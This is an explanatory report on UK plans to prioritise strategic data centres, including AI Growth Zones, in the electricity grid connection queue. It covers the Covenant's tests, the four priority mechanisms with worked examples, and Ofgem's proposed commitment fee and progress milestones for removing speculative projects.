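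The environmental test is the easiest to check because it sets a numerical target for new sites, a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better. This ratio is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a site whose computers draw 100 MW should need no more than 30 MW for cooling, lighting and everything else. Strategic data centres should also publish annual figures on their energy and water use, emissions and heat reuse.

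The other tests are more open to interpretation. The Local Benefit Plan must go beyond the contributions developers already make through the planning system. The money could go on transport, parks or town centres, and the local community should have a say in how it is spent. But Bot Mutiny, which examined the full text, noted that the government gives no amounts. A developer and a council could disagree widely about what "substantial" means for a 500 MW site.

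Some of the tests may also be hard for one company to meet alone. A data centre operator can hire apprentices, but it can contribute to British AI hardware only if there are suitable British products to buy or develop. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, only the most strategically important sites are expected to make that contribution.

#### Who decides, and what they can offer

The Minister for AI's Ministerial Control Centre will run the government's side of the bargain, with support from the Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury and energy ministers. Alexander quotes the Covenant's promise that it will "use the power of the state" to get sites connected and through planning sooner.

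Projects with "sufficient strategic value" could get reserved, reallocated or transferred grid connections. They could also get help finding places where power may be available before 2030. A smaller group of "exceptionally strategic" projects could also generate power on site while they wait for a grid connection, under strict conditions.

A data centre would therefore have to meet the five tests and persuade the government that it was strategic enough. It is unclear how the control centre will fit with the scoring process in the March annex. The control centre could take over choosing data centres and leave everything else to the Connections Accelerator Service, or it could speed up projects that the service has already picked. The first option would make it harder to compare a data centre with a hospital, because different people would be judging them.

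#### Voluntary, with a reward

Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing the tests. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". Jones contrasted it with Denmark, which is moving data centres to the back of its connection queue.

That criticism is fair for data centres that do not want government help. But for those that do, getting a connection several years early could determine whether a project goes ahead, and the government can withhold it until the developer has made firm commitments.

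Once a site is connected, the government has given the developer the main thing it had to offer, while the developer still has years of local investment, reporting and apprenticeships to deliver. Ministers could deal with this by writing the promises into binding agreements, but Bot Mutiny's account does not mention any such requirement.

#### The missing definition

In October the government promised to define a strategic data centre, but it did not appear to have published the definition by early December. Developers therefore cannot tell whether meeting the five published tests would earn them any help.

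The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), published on the same day as the Covenant, is unlikely to fill the gap. It is open for consultation until 8 January 2027 and applies only to England. DSIT said in 2025 that the statement would help identify data centres of national significance for planning purposes. The government could use those planning thresholds for grid connections too, but it would still need a separate approach for Scotland and Wales, where three of the five growth zones are.

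### Data centres outside the growth zones

The data centre industry asked for a clear definition of strategic projects on the day the consultation opened. Matt Evans, chief operating officer of the technology trade body techUK, called the proposals encouraging in techUK's *DESNZ consults on cutting down electricity demand connection queue* (2026), and asked that the definition recognise different types of data centre "both within and outside of AI Growth Zones".

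Of the 206 data centre projects of 100 MW or more in NESO's survey of the transmission queue, 166 are smaller than 500 MW. Several data centres can share a zone, so these projects are not excluded by their size, but they must be in the right place. That requirement would understandably worry operators, because a company that has already bought land and obtained planning permission elsewhere cannot easily move.

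Many data centres also do work that has little connection to AI. Clark and colleagues distinguish AI facilities from co-location sites, which rent space to many customers, and from centres that companies run for themselves. A 60 MW co-location site might hold the systems of banks and hospitals, and its failure could cause more immediate harm than the loss of a much larger AI training site. Under the March proposals, the co-location site would face the same tougher conditions for staying in the queue as any other data centre, with no promise of priority.

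Ministers have not ruled out sites outside the zones. The economic and social criteria apply to projects anywhere in Great Britain, and the Covenant's tests do not require a data centre to be in a zone. The government may also need these sites to reach the 6 GW of AI data centre capacity it wants by 2030, because five zones at the 500 MW minimum would supply only 2.5 GW.

Outside the zones, AI data centres therefore have a better outlook than ordinary ones. The 6 GW estimate and the Covenant's expectation about British hardware are both specific to AI. An ordinary co-location site would probably have to rely on its value to public services or on a national security boost.

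Ministers cannot fully satisfy techUK, however, because priority is useful only if most projects do not have it. If three data centres on the list are competing for the last 200 MW at a substation, NESO still has to choose between them, and the government has not published a ranking within the list.

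## How priority changes the order of the queue

NESO offers capacity in queue order, so projects near the front get the earliest connection dates. The March proposals would let a project on the government's list go first when another project gives up its capacity, when NESO sets capacity aside for the future, and when NESO ranks a new batch of applications. The October Covenant added a fourth route, in which a strategic data centre takes over another developer's connection contract.

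The priority project gets what it needs in all four of the UK Government's hypothetical cases. The government gave much less detail about the projects around it, so readers have to work out from the dates what those projects lose.

### Reallocating capacity that another project gives up

In the main example, a 200 MW AI data centre has been offered a connection in 2033 but wants one in 2029. Two other data centres are ahead of it at the same substation, one of 200 MW due in 2029 and one of 100 MW due in 2031. Ministers name the AI data centre in a designated document and give it a unique identifier, so that NESO knows which substation and how much capacity it needs. Soon afterwards, the data centre due in 2029 drops out, which frees 200 MW at the substation and on the overhead line.

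Under the current rules, NESO and the transmission owner review the projects further back in the queue and the allocation of the substation's bays, the slots where customers' cables and switchgear connect. They decide the 100 MW data centre is the best fit for the freed capacity. The AI data centre also moves up, but only partly, getting half its power in 2031 and half in 2033.

Under the proposal, NESO passes over the 100 MW data centre and checks with the transmission owner that the bays would suit the AI data centre. It then invites the AI data centre's developer to reapply at the next application window for a 2029 connection date. Once the developer has secured that date, it can commit the money to build.

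| Capacity | Original date | After the exit, current rules | After the exit, with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW data centre | 2031 | 2029 | 2031 |
| AI data centre, first 100 MW | 2033 | 2031 | 2029 |
| AI data centre, second 100 MW | 2033 | 2033 | 2029 |

The government's example implies the 2029 date for the 100 MW data centre but does not state it. The AI data centre could get 100 MW in 2031 only if the smaller project had moved up the queue and freed that capacity.

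Priority therefore means the smaller project connects two years later than it otherwise would have. Whether that is unfair depends on what its developer was entitled to expect. The project still connects in 2031, the date in its contract. But it was next in line, and under the existing rules its developer could reasonably have hoped for an earlier connection when a project ahead of it dropped out.

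The example probably overstates what priority achieves. The project that leaves frees 200 MW, and under the current rules the smaller data centre takes only 100 MW of it. The government does not explain what happens to the other 100 MW in 2029. There may be a physical reason to leave it unused, such as an empty bay that can serve only one site. If there isn't, NESO could give it to the AI data centre, which would then have half its power in 2029 and the rest in 2031 without priority. In that case, all 300 MW would be connected by 2031 with or without priority, and priority would only bring 100 MW forward by two years while delaying another developer's 100 MW by as long.

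Developers further back in the queue could gain. Once the AI data centre has moved from 2033 to 2029, NESO can offer the 200 MW reserved for it in 2033 to another developer, if the transmission owner still builds the works planned for that year.

The example is also simplified, because the project that leaves is exactly the right size and at the same substation. The government accepts that reallocation will suit a strategic project only if it is similar to the one leaving and reasonably close to the released capacity. For instance, 200 MW released in Kent would not help a growth zone in North Wales. The transmission owner must also be able to finish the connection by 2029, which is easier if it has already started work for the project that left.

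#### A port with a deadline

The second reallocation example covers a longer period. A major port applies in 2027, and NESO offers it a 50 MW connection for 2040. The port replaces its equipment every ten years and is next due to do so in 2036. If it doesn't have the power by then, it will have to buy another set of fuel-burning machines, and its emissions will continue until 2046.

The port applies again at the next window, this time for 2036, and gets a priority position. This position does not create any capacity, but in 2028 a 60 MW data centre due to connect in 2036 leaves the queue at the same substation. NESO offers 50 MW to the port before anyone else, and the transmission owner manages to bring the port's connection works forward.

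If the data centre had stayed in the queue, the port would still be waiting until 2040. This kind of priority is a right of first refusal, so it has no effect until a suitable project drops out.

The port has a good case, because connecting it four years earlier avoids ten more years of emissions. But the government does not describe the project that would otherwise have received the 50 MW, which could be another speculative data centre or a factory with an equally pressing deadline.

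### Reserving capacity before there is a project

NESO can already reserve connection points and capacity for projects that are not ready to apply. It might do so for a future round of offshore wind leasing by the Crown Estate, which manages the seabed, or for an interconnector. The draft rules would extend this power to demand projects that the Secretary of State names in a direction.

The government gives the example of a hypothetical future growth zone that needs 500 MW in 2034. Officials have in mind an established developer with credible plans but no land and no connection application. Once the government announces the zone, NESO reserves 500 MW for "Project V", a placeholder with no named company, and treats Project V as though it had already passed Gate 2.

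The transmission owner can now begin work on the network. In 2028 the developer buys its land, applies in the next application window and takes over the connection agreement from NESO. If it then meets the usual milestones, it connects in 2034.

Without the reservation, the developer would have to join the queue in 2028, behind everyone who had applied in the meantime. With it, the developer gains the time between the reservation and 2028. The other applicants lose access to 500 MW, even though nobody is using it and the site may not have been built on yet. They would get later connection dates or have to wait for the grid to be reinforced.

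Priority for data centres might also delay generation projects. Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade association, asked the government to clarify how reserving capacity for strategic demand would affect the generation queue, and whether it would cause further delays. The worry is reasonable because a wind farm and a data centre may need bays at the same substation and the same engineers to build them. However, a new 500 MW user could help generators in an area with more wind power than the lines can carry away.

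It is also unclear who could claim the reservation. The government had one developer in mind, but the reservation does not name it, and a rival might buy suitable land in the zone first. Landowners would know that 500 MW was coming before either company made an offer, and could raise their prices.

#### If the developer never comes

A reservation has no developer to post securities, so NESO does this instead, "securitising the costs of works" until the real project is ready. When the developer takes over the agreement in 2028, it also takes over all the liabilities.

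The government does not explain who would pay if no developer took over a reservation, and the consultation's list of possible costs does not include an abandoned one. Electricity consumers would probably pay, because NESO is a public body with no private shareholders to absorb a loss, and the government expects to fund the priority measures through network charges, which consumers pay in their bills.

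The amount at risk depends mostly on when the plan fails. In 2028, six years before the connection date, the transmission owner might have spent money mainly on design and surveys. By 2032 it could have a half-built substation. Another customer might be able to use some of it, but money spent on equipment that only the growth zone needed would be hard to recover.

An expiry date would limit the loss and return the 500 MW to the queue. The consultation's glossary describes existing reservations as lasting until an expiry date, but the draft licence condition does not require the minister to set one.

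Until 2028 the expected developer has no liabilities for the reserved capacity and can withdraw. This is much like the free option that ministers want to take away from other data centres. It may be justified for a site of national importance, but consumers would bear the risk that the government had chosen badly.

### Ranking first in a batch

Once an application window closes, NESO works out the order for each part of the network. The order depends partly on when each developer secured its land.

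The government's example is a green steel plant that needs 100 MW by 2033, one of seven demand projects seeking capacity in the same constrained area. The network can connect only the first three before it needs wider reinforcement, which will not be ready until 2038. The plant ranks fifth because of when it secured its land, so it would get a 2038 connection date. Designation allows NESO to rank it first and offer it a 2033 date.

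The government ends the example there, but the network still has room for only three projects before 2038, so one of the original three has to wait until at least then. The table labels the other six projects A to F, in their original order.

| Project | Without priority | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 2033 | 2nd, 2033 |
| B | 2nd, 2033 | 3rd, 2033 |
| C | 3rd, 2033 | 4th, 2038 |
| D | 4th, 2038 | 5th, 2038 |
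| Steel plant | 5th, 2038 | 1st, 2033 |
| E | 6th, 2038 | 6th, 2038 |
| F | 7th, 2038 | 7th, 2038 |

The steel plant connects five years earlier, and Project C connects five years later. Projects A, B and D each drop one place in the queue but keep their connection dates, and nothing changes for E and F.

This assumes that the projects are about the same size. The government gives no figures except the plant's 100 MW. If C needed only 50 MW, moving it back might not free enough capacity for the plant, and B might have to wait as well. If C needed 300 MW, the plant would use a third of the freed capacity, and NESO might be able to connect D early too.

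With two strategic projects in the batch, B would also slip to 2038. With three, all the early places would go to projects on the government's list. A 500 MW growth zone added to the same batch could have the same effect by itself, because it would need five times as much capacity as the steel plant.

NESO ranks the batch before it makes offers, so C's developer would not lose a contract. It would receive an offer for 2038, and the draft rules do not require anyone to tell it that it would otherwise have had 2033. The developer might guess the reason from the published list of strategic projects, but it could not easily check. The loss is larger than in the AI data centre example and harder to see.

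This mechanism would exist only on the transmission network, because the regional networks have no application windows and so no batches to rank.

### How far the losses would spread

The UK Government expects reservation and reallocation to have "modest effects" at first. It did not explain why, but its examples suggest some reasons. Reallocation has to wait for the right project to leave the queue, and the reserved capacity is for 2034. The list may also be short.

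Even if priority has little effect nationally, it could have serious effects in particular places, because a project can lose out only if it needs the same substation or lines as a strategic one. If speculative projects gave up 400 MW at a substation where a growth zone needs 500 MW, the zone could take all of it, leaving none for the serious developers who had waited behind those projects.

As the government describes them, none of the three mechanisms would take away a connection date that a developer already has in a signed agreement. But a developer that needs to change its agreement, perhaps because planning permission took longer than expected, may have to apply again and could then rank behind strategic projects.

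Keeping an existing connection date also does little to help a developer if the date is too late to be useful. According to *Ofgem's plan to cull the data centre connection queue*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, only 11 GW of demand is due to connect before 2030, less than a tenth of the 125 GW in the queue in June 2025. Many of the other developers presumably hope to move up when weaker projects leave, and priority would reduce their chances.

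The government recognises part of this problem. In its analysis, it lists as a cost to developers that released capacity would no longer typically go to the next project in line. It also acknowledges that delays to other projects may have costs, but does not estimate them. It does not discuss a project in C's position, which would get a later first offer because of how NESO ranked the batch.

The government argues that a faster connection may decide whether a strategic project goes ahead. The same must sometimes be true of the projects it pushes back in the queue. If a £500 million factory goes ahead because of priority and a £400 million one nearby is cancelled, the country has gained £100 million of investment, not £500 million. If the cancelled factory was the better project, the country is worse off.

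The government promised a separate analysis of costs and benefits, and expected the net effect to be too small to require a full impact assessment. It is hard to be confident of that before knowing which projects are on the priority list and which ones they would overtake in the queue.

### Taking over another developer's contract

Under the Covenant's fourth route, as Bot Mutiny describes the plan, a data centre contract with a connection date before 2030 would transfer to a strategically important data centre. In reallocation, by contrast, a developer gives up its capacity and NESO decides who gets it next. Transferred capacity might never return to the queue, in which case the next project in line would have no chance of getting it.

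Taking over another developer's site and connection contract is potentially the quickest of the four routes because very little changes on the network. For example, a developer might have a 150 MW contract for 2028 but no customer. A strategic operator that has customers, but would otherwise wait until 2034 for a connection, could take over both the site and the contract, and the transmission owner could carry on building the same connection.

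Transferring a contract becomes much harder if the operator wants the power somewhere else. A contract for one substation does not create spare capacity at another, and engineers would have to study and design a new connection. Transfers would therefore work best for operators that already have land near the same substation or can move to the seller's site, which an AI Growth Zone cannot do.

Developers already consider buying existing connection agreements. *Securing data centre power*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes how NESO's pause on new applications pushed them to consider this. Powered land developers depend on similar deals. The government's involvement would be new, and ministers have not explained what they would do. They might only introduce buyers to sellers, or they might change the rules to make transfers between sites easier.

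The supply of suitable contracts is limited. The 11 GW due before 2030 includes projects that are not data centres. Some of the data centres are well advanced, and their developers will not want to sell. By comparison, HM Treasury wants 6 GW of AI data centre capacity in the UK by 2030, although some of that may already be running or have an early connection date.

#### Consent, price and law

Bot Mutiny reports that the government will "facilitate" transfers, which suggests that the current holder would have to agree. Section 17 of the Planning and Infrastructure Act gives ministers power over signed agreements, but it is doubtful that they could use it to give one company's contract to another without the holder's consent. A developer that lost a valuable contract this way would have good reason to sue. The government has not announced any plan to force transfers.

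If transfers are voluntary, the holder of a place will want to be paid for it. A 2028 connection is scarce, so a speculative developer could make a large profit from a place that cost very little to obtain. The prospect of a sale might persuade weak projects to stay in the queue, just as Ofgem is trying to drive them out with a new commitment fee. But the fee could also lower prices, because a developer that has to pay or risk a large sum to keep its place may accept a lower offer. Which effect is stronger would depend on the size of the fee and how badly strategic data centres need early dates.

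The government could cap the price of contracts, but a very low cap would give holders little reason to sell. It could also refuse to help transfer contracts from developers that never seriously planned to build. That would avoid rewarding speculation, but might rule out many of the contracts that would otherwise be easiest to obtain.

It is also legally unsettled whether a buyer would inherit the seller's milestones and securities, whether it would have to prove its readiness again, and whether the deal would have to wait for an application window. If the transfer involved a new site, it is also unclear whether NESO would keep the original date.

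These gaps matter now because companies are already deciding where to build. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers think the promise of faster connections could enable development, but that uncertainty about the conditions may complicate investment decisions. An operator might delay buying a site in the hope of government help. The holder of an early contract might turn down a reasonable offer and wait for a buyer with government backing.

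### What respondents supported and opposed

Without a government summary of responses to the March consultation, the widest evidence of opinion comes from Ofgem's call for input, which received 120 responses. Ofgem did not ask about priority, but some respondents commented on it. The call closed two days after the government published its proposals, so these comments are better evidence of support for priority in principle than of support for the detailed mechanisms.

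The responses also came mainly from the industry. Ofgem classed 57 of the 120 respondents as developers of demand projects or of both demand and generation. Three were local or mayoral authorities, three were private individuals and one was a non-governmental organisation. Very few responses came from people who might live near these projects or wait longer because of them.

Those who commented on priority generally favoured it. They broadly agreed that the queue would hold up important infrastructure if NESO could not distinguish strategic projects from the rest. They also supported using the Connections Accelerator Service to help AI Growth Zones. Some wanted a project's readiness to count as well as its benefits, which would reduce the risk of giving scarce capacity to a plan that later failed. A few proposed a faster route through Gate 2 for very large projects that were still being assessed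 as possible growth zones.

The criticism was mostly about who would benefit. A few respondents warned that a fast track for data centres would hold back industrial electrification, hydrogen production, vehicle charging and carbon capture. Others feared a two-tier system that would exclude valuable projects outside the growth zones. Respondents commonly asked for rules that would recognise a project's strategic value wherever the project was, and a few worried about smaller projects on the regional networks. Ofgem did not count how many respondents held each view.

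*Demand connections*, a commentary on the March proposals by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, predicts that industries left off the list will worry about access to limited capacity.

In its response to the March consultation, Energy UK welcomed the general direction but answered "neither agree nor disagree" when the government asked whether the three mechanisms would be effective. Its members include generators, energy suppliers and companies that build networks, so it has an interest in both queues.

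Its main objection was that the selection criteria left out effects on the environment and the electricity system. A data centre could score well on investment and jobs, go to the front of the queue in a congested area, and then raise the cost of running the network for everyone else. Energy UK wanted faster treatment for data centres that would accept limits on their power at busy times or install batteries, and suggested favouring sites close to power stations or wind farms. A few respondents to Ofgem also wanted flexible projects to go ahead of those that needed their full capacity guaranteed from the start.

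Energy UK also asked how many projects the government expected to leave the queue, and how it had reached its estimate. The number matters because reallocation works only if projects leave. If the government expects few to do so, the policy will depend much more on reservation and batch ranking, which can push back other applicants even when nobody leaves.

The association said that any other developer could consider priority for data centres unfair, and suggested that strict conditions could help to justify the policy. Six months later the Covenant added conditions, including support for flexibility and the reuse of waste heat, but its five tests do not require a data centre to be in a part of the network where it would help.

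Energy UK also pointed out that hydrogen producers can compete for government support through a process that prioritises "strategic" projects, but winning that support does not improve their place in the grid queue. It argued that demand projects with a government contract should get some priority, as generation projects with such contracts do.

Respondents to Ofgem generally supported using the new legal powers where the normal process was too slow. A few asked for consultation and an impact assessment before the changes took effect. Auctions had much less support, and some respondents feared they would give capacity to the companies with the most money.

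## Removing speculative data centres from the queue

Reallocation can help a port or a growth zone only if other projects give up their places in the queue. Curate, Ofgem's part of the reform, is meant to get weak projects to leave.

Ofgem consulted on Curate from 29 July to 16 September 2026 and proposed two measures. The first is a commitment fee, a large financial guarantee that a developer would lose if its project left the queue. The second is a series of deadlines for proving that a project has customers, equipment and money. Both would apply only to data centres, so a speculative hydrogen plant could keep its place for now. Ofgem may consider similar measures for other kinds of demand later.

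### The evidence on speculation

Ofgem has better evidence than it had in March. NESO sent transmission projects a mandatory information request on 13 March, and the DNOs ran a voluntary survey of distribution projects. Ofgem compared the replies with company records, but concluded only that there was "a material volume" of non-viable and speculative projects.

Part of its reasoning is that the many developers in the queue are competing for comparatively few customers, so many of their sites will probably never get one.

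The Stack's *300+ data centres jostle for new UK grid connections* quotes the view that "nobody in this industry believes all of that is real".

Many of the data centres in the queue may not be speculative. According to Greenberg Traurig, 71 of the 140 data centres in NESO's earlier survey, totalling about 20 GW, had a financial commitment and a final investment decision. Developers supplied these figures, and the share is surprisingly high given that they usually make a final investment decision shortly before construction. Even so, 20 GW would be more than three times what the government thinks the country will need by 2030.

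### The commitment fee

The fee would apply to data centres that ask for 40 MW or more. It would cover all such projects on the transmission network, but those on regional networks only if NESO has to assess their effect on the transmission system. Ofgem chose 40 MW because projects above that size account for 99% of the data centre capacity in the queue. It found only five regional projects over the threshold that would not have to pay the fee, all due to connect in 2027 or 2028.

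Ofgem would calculate the fee as a percentage of the average cost of building a data centre with the project's capacity. It put the average cost at £9.5 million per megawatt and consulted on a percentage between 2.5% and 7.5%, which would make the fee between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt.

| Capacity requested | Fee at 2.5% | Fee at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | £9.5 million | £28.5 million |
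| 100 MW | £23.75 million | £71.25 million |
| 200 MW | £47.5 million | £142.5 million |
| 500 MW | £118.75 million | £356.25 million |

A developer would have to guarantee the whole amount from the day it accepted a connection offer until the site went live. It could deposit cash, or provide a letter of credit or a bond from a bank or company that meets the existing rules. Many developers would presumably choose a bank guarantee, which carries an annual fee but leaves their cash free.

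The developer would get the full guarantee back when the site went live, but would lose it all if it abandoned the project or NESO terminated its agreement. If the developer reduced its capacity, it would lose the fee on the megawatts it gave up, so cutting a 200 MW request to 150 MW could cost £35.6 million. Ofgem would pass the forfeited money back to consumers through lower transmission charges.

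The rules would also make it harder to hold a place in the queue with one technology and then switch to another. A battery project that became a data centre would have to post the fee and might lose its place. A data centre that became something else would forfeit its fee. Every demand project would have to send a declaration, signed by a director, stating whether it was a data centre. If NESO discovered before the site went live that the declaration was false, the project would lose its connection agreement.

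Developers still have an incentive to stay just under the threshold, since a 39 MW data centre would pay nothing. Ofgem said it would watch for a rise in applications of this size and might lower the threshold.

#### A high fee by international standards

Ofgem cited fees of €40,000 per megawatt in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and apparently $70,000 in the US state of Georgia. The bottom of Ofgem's own range is several times higher than these fees. Ofgem called the foreign examples "relevant but imperfect comparators" because the terms differ and some of the schemes are too new to judge.

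Developers in Great Britain already post securities against the cost of their connection works. In a sample of 19 data centres, Ofgem found that the securities required under current rules averaged 11.2% of total project cost, with a median of 7.9%. This seems to conflict with Ofgem's claim that a place in the queue is cheap to hold. The likely explanation is that the securities cover what the network company spends on the connection, so a developer that leaves before work begins probably loses little.

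A separate rule change, CMP417, would reduce those securities to an average of 0.2% of project cost when a developer accepts its offer. When the consultation opened, Ofgem had not decided whether to approve it. With both changes, the average project in the sample would have to guarantee between 2.7% and 7.7% of its cost at that stage, which is less than now. But it would lose nearly all of that money if it left the queue, even if the network company had not started work.

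### Projects already in the queue

Developers that had already signed an offer under the reformed process would have three months from the start of the scheme to post the guarantee. Those with an unsigned offer would have two months. Data centres due to go live within six months of the start would be exempt.

A developer could leave without paying the fee at any time before the scheme began. It is less clear what would happen to one that left during the three months without posting anything. Ofgem described that period as time for developers to assess their projects' prospects, but elsewhere said that they could no longer leave for free once the fee took effect. A cautious developer would leave before then, so a large share of those leaving could do so just before the start date.

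Ofgem also asked whether developers that left because of the fee should be excused from the other cancellation charges they owed. Waiving those charges would encourage more developers to leave. However, network companies may already have spent money on their connections, and other customers might have to cover those costs.

The fee could change later with building costs. If it rose, developers would have three months to leave without forfeiting what they had already guaranteed. That seems fair to a company facing a cost it did not agree to, but it would give speculators another way to leave without paying. Some might stay in the queue hoping for an increase.

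The proposed exemptions do not include projects on the government's strategic list. A data centre in an AI Growth Zone would therefore have to post the fee too, but only after its developer had accepted an offer or taken over a connection that NESO had reserved.

### How the fee changes the decision to hold a place

A simple model shows why a fee can remove weak projects without costing strong ones much. Suppose a place in the queue is worth V to a developer if the project succeeds, and the chance of success is p. The developer loses the fee, F, if the project fails, and spends c on holding the place whatever happens. Its average gain is:

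pV − (1 − p)F − c

Holding the place is worthwhile only if that is more than zero, which means:

p > (F + c) / (V + F)

The table applies this to a 200 MW site, with assumed values for V and c. Holding the place costs £2 million in total. The place is worth £100 million to a land developer that plans to sell the site, or £300 million to a company that plans to build and run the data centre. The £300 million figure is roughly in line with Ofgem's financial model, in which a 100 MW data centre connecting in 2032 is worth £163 million before any fee.

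| Lowest chance of success at which holding pays | No fee | £47.5 million fee | £142.5 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land developer, V = £100 million | 2% | 34% | 60% |
| Data centre company, V = £300 million | Under 1% | 14% | 33% |

Without a fee, the land developer breaks even if a site has a one in 50 chance of success, so it makes sense to apply for sites that will almost certainly fail. With a fee of £47.5 million, the bottom of Ofgem's range, it needs a chance of about one in three. Trebling the fee raises that to three in five, so in this example the first £47.5 million raises the break-even chance by more than the next £95 million does.

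The fee would also discourage the duplicate applications that serious companies make as a precaution. A company that held four 200 MW places but intended to build only one data centre would expect to lose three fees, a total of between £142.5 million and £427.5 million.

#### Do the release terms fit the model?

The terms match the model in the main respect, because a developer gets the fee back if it builds and loses it if it gives up. But a guarantee costs money even when the project succeeds. At an assumed bank charge of 2% a year, a £142.5 million guarantee would cost £17.1 million over six years. That would raise the chance of success the land developer needs from 60% to 67%.

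A land developer succeeds by selling its site rather than building on it, so its p is the chance of finding a buyer willing to take on the guarantee. The buyer would probably pay less for a site with such a large liability, so V would fall too. Ofgem expects some land developers to respond by selling earlier.

Once a developer has posted the guarantee in the model, it is certain to lose the whole fee if it leaves, so it will stay as long as its chance of success, p, is greater than c / (V + F). With the higher fee, that threshold is less than 1% for the land developer, or about 8% if it still has six years of bank charges to pay. A developer that joined with a 70% chance of success would stay even if the chance fell to 20%.

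The fee is therefore much better at keeping weak projects out of the queue than at getting failing ones to leave. When Ofgem compared the options, it gave its preferred design only three out of five for encouraging developers to withdraw. Removing projects that fail after joining depends mostly on the milestones.

### Proving that a project is making progress

Projects in the queue must already meet milestones for planning permission, design and construction. Ofgem would add three sets of checks for data centres on both networks. It favours applying them to sites with at least 10 MW of computing load, a lower threshold than the one for the fee.

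The deadlines depend on how far away the connection date is. The table shows them for a data centre that signs its agreement in January 2027 and is due to connect in January 2034.

| Deadline | Existing requirement | New requirement for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | None | Choose a business model and give early, non-binding evidence of who will use the site |
| January 2030 | Begin the planning process | None |
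| July 2031 | Obtain planning permission | Order major electrical equipment, such as transformers |
| July 2032 | Agree a construction plan | Prove financial and technical capability; if leasing or selling, show a binding customer contract |

A developer could prove its finances with an investment-grade credit rating, meaning at least BBB− from Standard & Poor's or Fitch, or Baa3 from Moody's. A parent company's rating would count only if the parent had legally committed to support the project. A developer without a rating could use a bank letter of credit, a cash deposit or similar support, but Ofgem has not said how much the developer would need.

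The customer contract would have to cover at least 20% of the site's computing capacity for at least one year. Ofgem also considered accepting a contract of any size or requiring 50%, but preferred 20% because a co-location site often signs up many customers gradually. For technical capability, an independent assessor would have to certify the design against one of three recognised standards.

Ofgem did not add a planning test. In its June summary of responses, 53 of the 120 respondents supported using planning permission to show that a project was ready. Of these, 21 favoured outline permission, which settles the principle of a development but leaves the details until later, and only four expressly favoured full permission. A planning test is difficult because full permission typically lapses after three years and outline permission after five, and many projects will wait longer than that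 for a connection. The design may also depend on a customer that has not yet signed a contract.

A developer that missed a deadline or sent inadequate evidence could lose its place in the queue and its commitment fee. Ofgem asked whether some developers should first get a chance to correct the problem. Existing projects signed under the reformed process would have an extra six months to meet each deadline for their stage of development. Projects that had already met the existing milestones up to the construction plan would be exempt, as would those within six months of going live.

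These checks would often come too late to help a strategic project. If the data centre in the table failed its finance test in July 2032, NESO would have 18 months to find another project that could use the January 2034 connection. A port that already had its land and permissions might be ready in time, but a new growth zone probably would not.

The first check comes early enough, but it is weak. A memorandum of understanding with a possible customer would satisfy it, and Ofgem did not propose to limit how many competing sites one customer could support. A stricter test at that stage would be hard to meet, because customers often want a firm connection date before they sign.

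### How much capacity might leave

Ofgem did not estimate how much capacity would leave the queue. It said it was trying to discourage projects that were unlikely to be built, not to reduce the queue to a set size. It therefore could not answer Energy UK's question about how many projects would leave.

Ofgem came closest to a forecast when it announced the consultation, saying that earlier connection reforms had brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years and that it expected a "similar impact" on demand connections. But the 7.8 GW counts projects that gained earlier dates, not capacity that left the queue. The earlier reforms also worked differently, by testing whether projects were ready and needed.

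The measures could have a large effect. If every data centre of 40 MW or more in the 73 GW queue stayed, developers would together have to guarantee between about £17 billion and £51 billion. Some companies could afford their share, but landowners and small property firms with several sites would struggle. Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) predicts that the measures will probably become "an outright cull" and asks what will happen to viable projects.

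### What respondents told Ofgem

Ofgem had already asked about a fee in its call for input in February and March. It reported that 76 of the 120 respondents supported one, 14 opposed it and 30 gave no view. Supporters included 28 of the 40 respondents it identified as data centre developers. That makes sense, because a serious developer may gain more from a shorter queue than it loses by providing a guarantee. Stronger tests of readiness and progress had more support, with 86 in favour and six against.

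Respondents were less keen on the kind of fee Ofgem chose. Some supported more than one option.

| Option | Supporters | Ofgem's score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guarantee, returned in one go (chosen) | 18 | 16 |
| Deposit returned in stages | 31 | 13 |
| Guarantee that rises over time | 36 | 14 |
| Non-refundable fee | 5 | Not scored |

Ofgem scored three options out of five on each of four objectives: deterring weak projects, encouraging them to withdraw, encouraging progress, and being simple to run. Without the simplicity scores, the options would have tied on 11 points. Ofgem added simplicity as an objective after the call for input. It said the scores informed its choice but did not determine it.

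Simplicity matters because Ofgem wants the rules in force quickly and NESO would have to administer them for hundreds of projects. But the scores do not show that a fixed guarantee would work better than one that rises over time. The rising guarantee got full marks for encouraging failing projects to withdraw, which is where the fixed one is weakest.

The technology industry broadly wanted action, and the trade body techUK called the reforms urgent in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026). Ofgem said it would publish the responses to the July consultation alongside its decision.

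### Would the fee favour the largest companies?

Several respondents to the call for input worried that a high fee would shut out smaller developers. *Datacentre Connections* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Frontier Economics, develops this argument. It accepts that speculation is a problem but says a large guarantee could reward companies for having money rather than for making progress.

The paper mainly argues that the developer of a 500 MW project might have to guarantee roughly £120 million to £360 million at least four years before a customer was likely to commit. The project's connection date might be seven years away, while hyperscalers, the largest technology companies, tend to secure space only two or three years before they need it. A bank might not provide that much support in 2027, even for a site that would be good in 2034.

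The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in *Ofgem's Curate consultation* that the fee could fall due before a developer had secured all its land and planning rights. A developer that was later refused permission could lose the whole fee, even if it had done everything it could to build.

Frontier Economics also argues that specialist developers are useful because they know how to assemble land, get planning permission and work with local people. If the fee drives them out, hyperscalers may find fewer sites ready to build on and may invest in other countries instead. The consultancy suggests asking for outline planning permission and a smaller guarantee at first, then raising the guarantee as the project advances.

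Ofgem had anticipated much of this. It argued that a developer that cannot post a reasonable fee probably cannot attract a customer or finance either, and that investors are better placed than a regulator to judge a project. It also decided against testing developers' track records, which would have disadvantaged new companies, and proposed an alternative for companies without a credit rating.

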